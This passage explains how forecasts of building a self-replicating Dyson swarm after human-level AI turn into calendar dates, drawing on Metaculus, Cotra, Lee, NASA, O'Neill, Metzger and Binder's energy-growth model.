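Assuming human-level rather than superintelligent AI also doesn't make the estimates cautious about dates, because no machine has yet matched people across all mental and physical work. An estimate can be conservative about what happens after such a machine exists and still lead people to expect the swarm much too soon.

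### From a conditional estimate to a date

A conditional estimate gives the build time if certain things are true. A calendar forecast also requires the probability that those things will be true by a given date. Suppose the work after the AI arrives, from designing the seed to finishing the swarm, takes 15 years in every case. The swarm would then be complete in 2045 using the Metaculus median for general AI, in about 2051 using Cotra's ten years, and in about 2091 using Lee's median.

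A forecast also has to include the chance that someone builds the swarm. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the AI exists by 2036, a 40 percent chance that it could then produce a working seed within ten years, and a 25 percent chance that anyone with enough resources would pay for one. The chance that all three happen is

> 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 percent

These probabilities are made up, but they show how a swarm that could double every year might still be unlikely to exist by 2046.

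The dates in older studies turned out to be wrong, mostly because nobody started the work. NASA's 20-year programme would have produced a self-replicating factory around 2000 if it had begun on time. The plan for a Dyson swarm around Mars needed a landing in 2024 that didn't happen. In the 1980s, Gerard O'Neill estimated that an orbiting colony could pay for itself only with more than 10,000 people. Metzger and colleagues concluded that a colony that large was unlikely to be built, so they relied on robots instead. They predicted that after a couple more decades robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth, and that date is still some years away.

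In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 0.3 percent chance that a Dyson swarm will be under construction five years after AGI, down from 1 percent in December 2024. At that point 37 people had answered the question, posed by will_aldred, with forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 10 percent. *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the Metaculus series that includes the question, assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction, so the low figure doesn't reflect that risk.

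Forecasts for the wider economy are harder to compare with Binder's, because Binder measures physical output and warns that GDP can be misleading when the prices of manufactured goods collapse. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4 percent a year. At that rate the economy would double in a little under ten years, which looks far slower than an industrial explosion.

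Energy use is a better comparison. The page for will_aldred's question also lists a forecast that humanity will use 422,000 terawatt-hours a year five years after AGI, or about 48 terawatts, roughly 2.4 times the 2022 level. In Binder's transition model, American electricity output doubles in about four years and again in the next two, so it reaches about 2.8 times its starting level after five years. The forecasters may therefore expect an industrial boom close to Binder's, even though they give almost no chance that anyone will have begun a swarm around the Sun by then. However, only 28 people made the energy forecast, and it ranges from 243,000 to 967,000 terawatt-hours.
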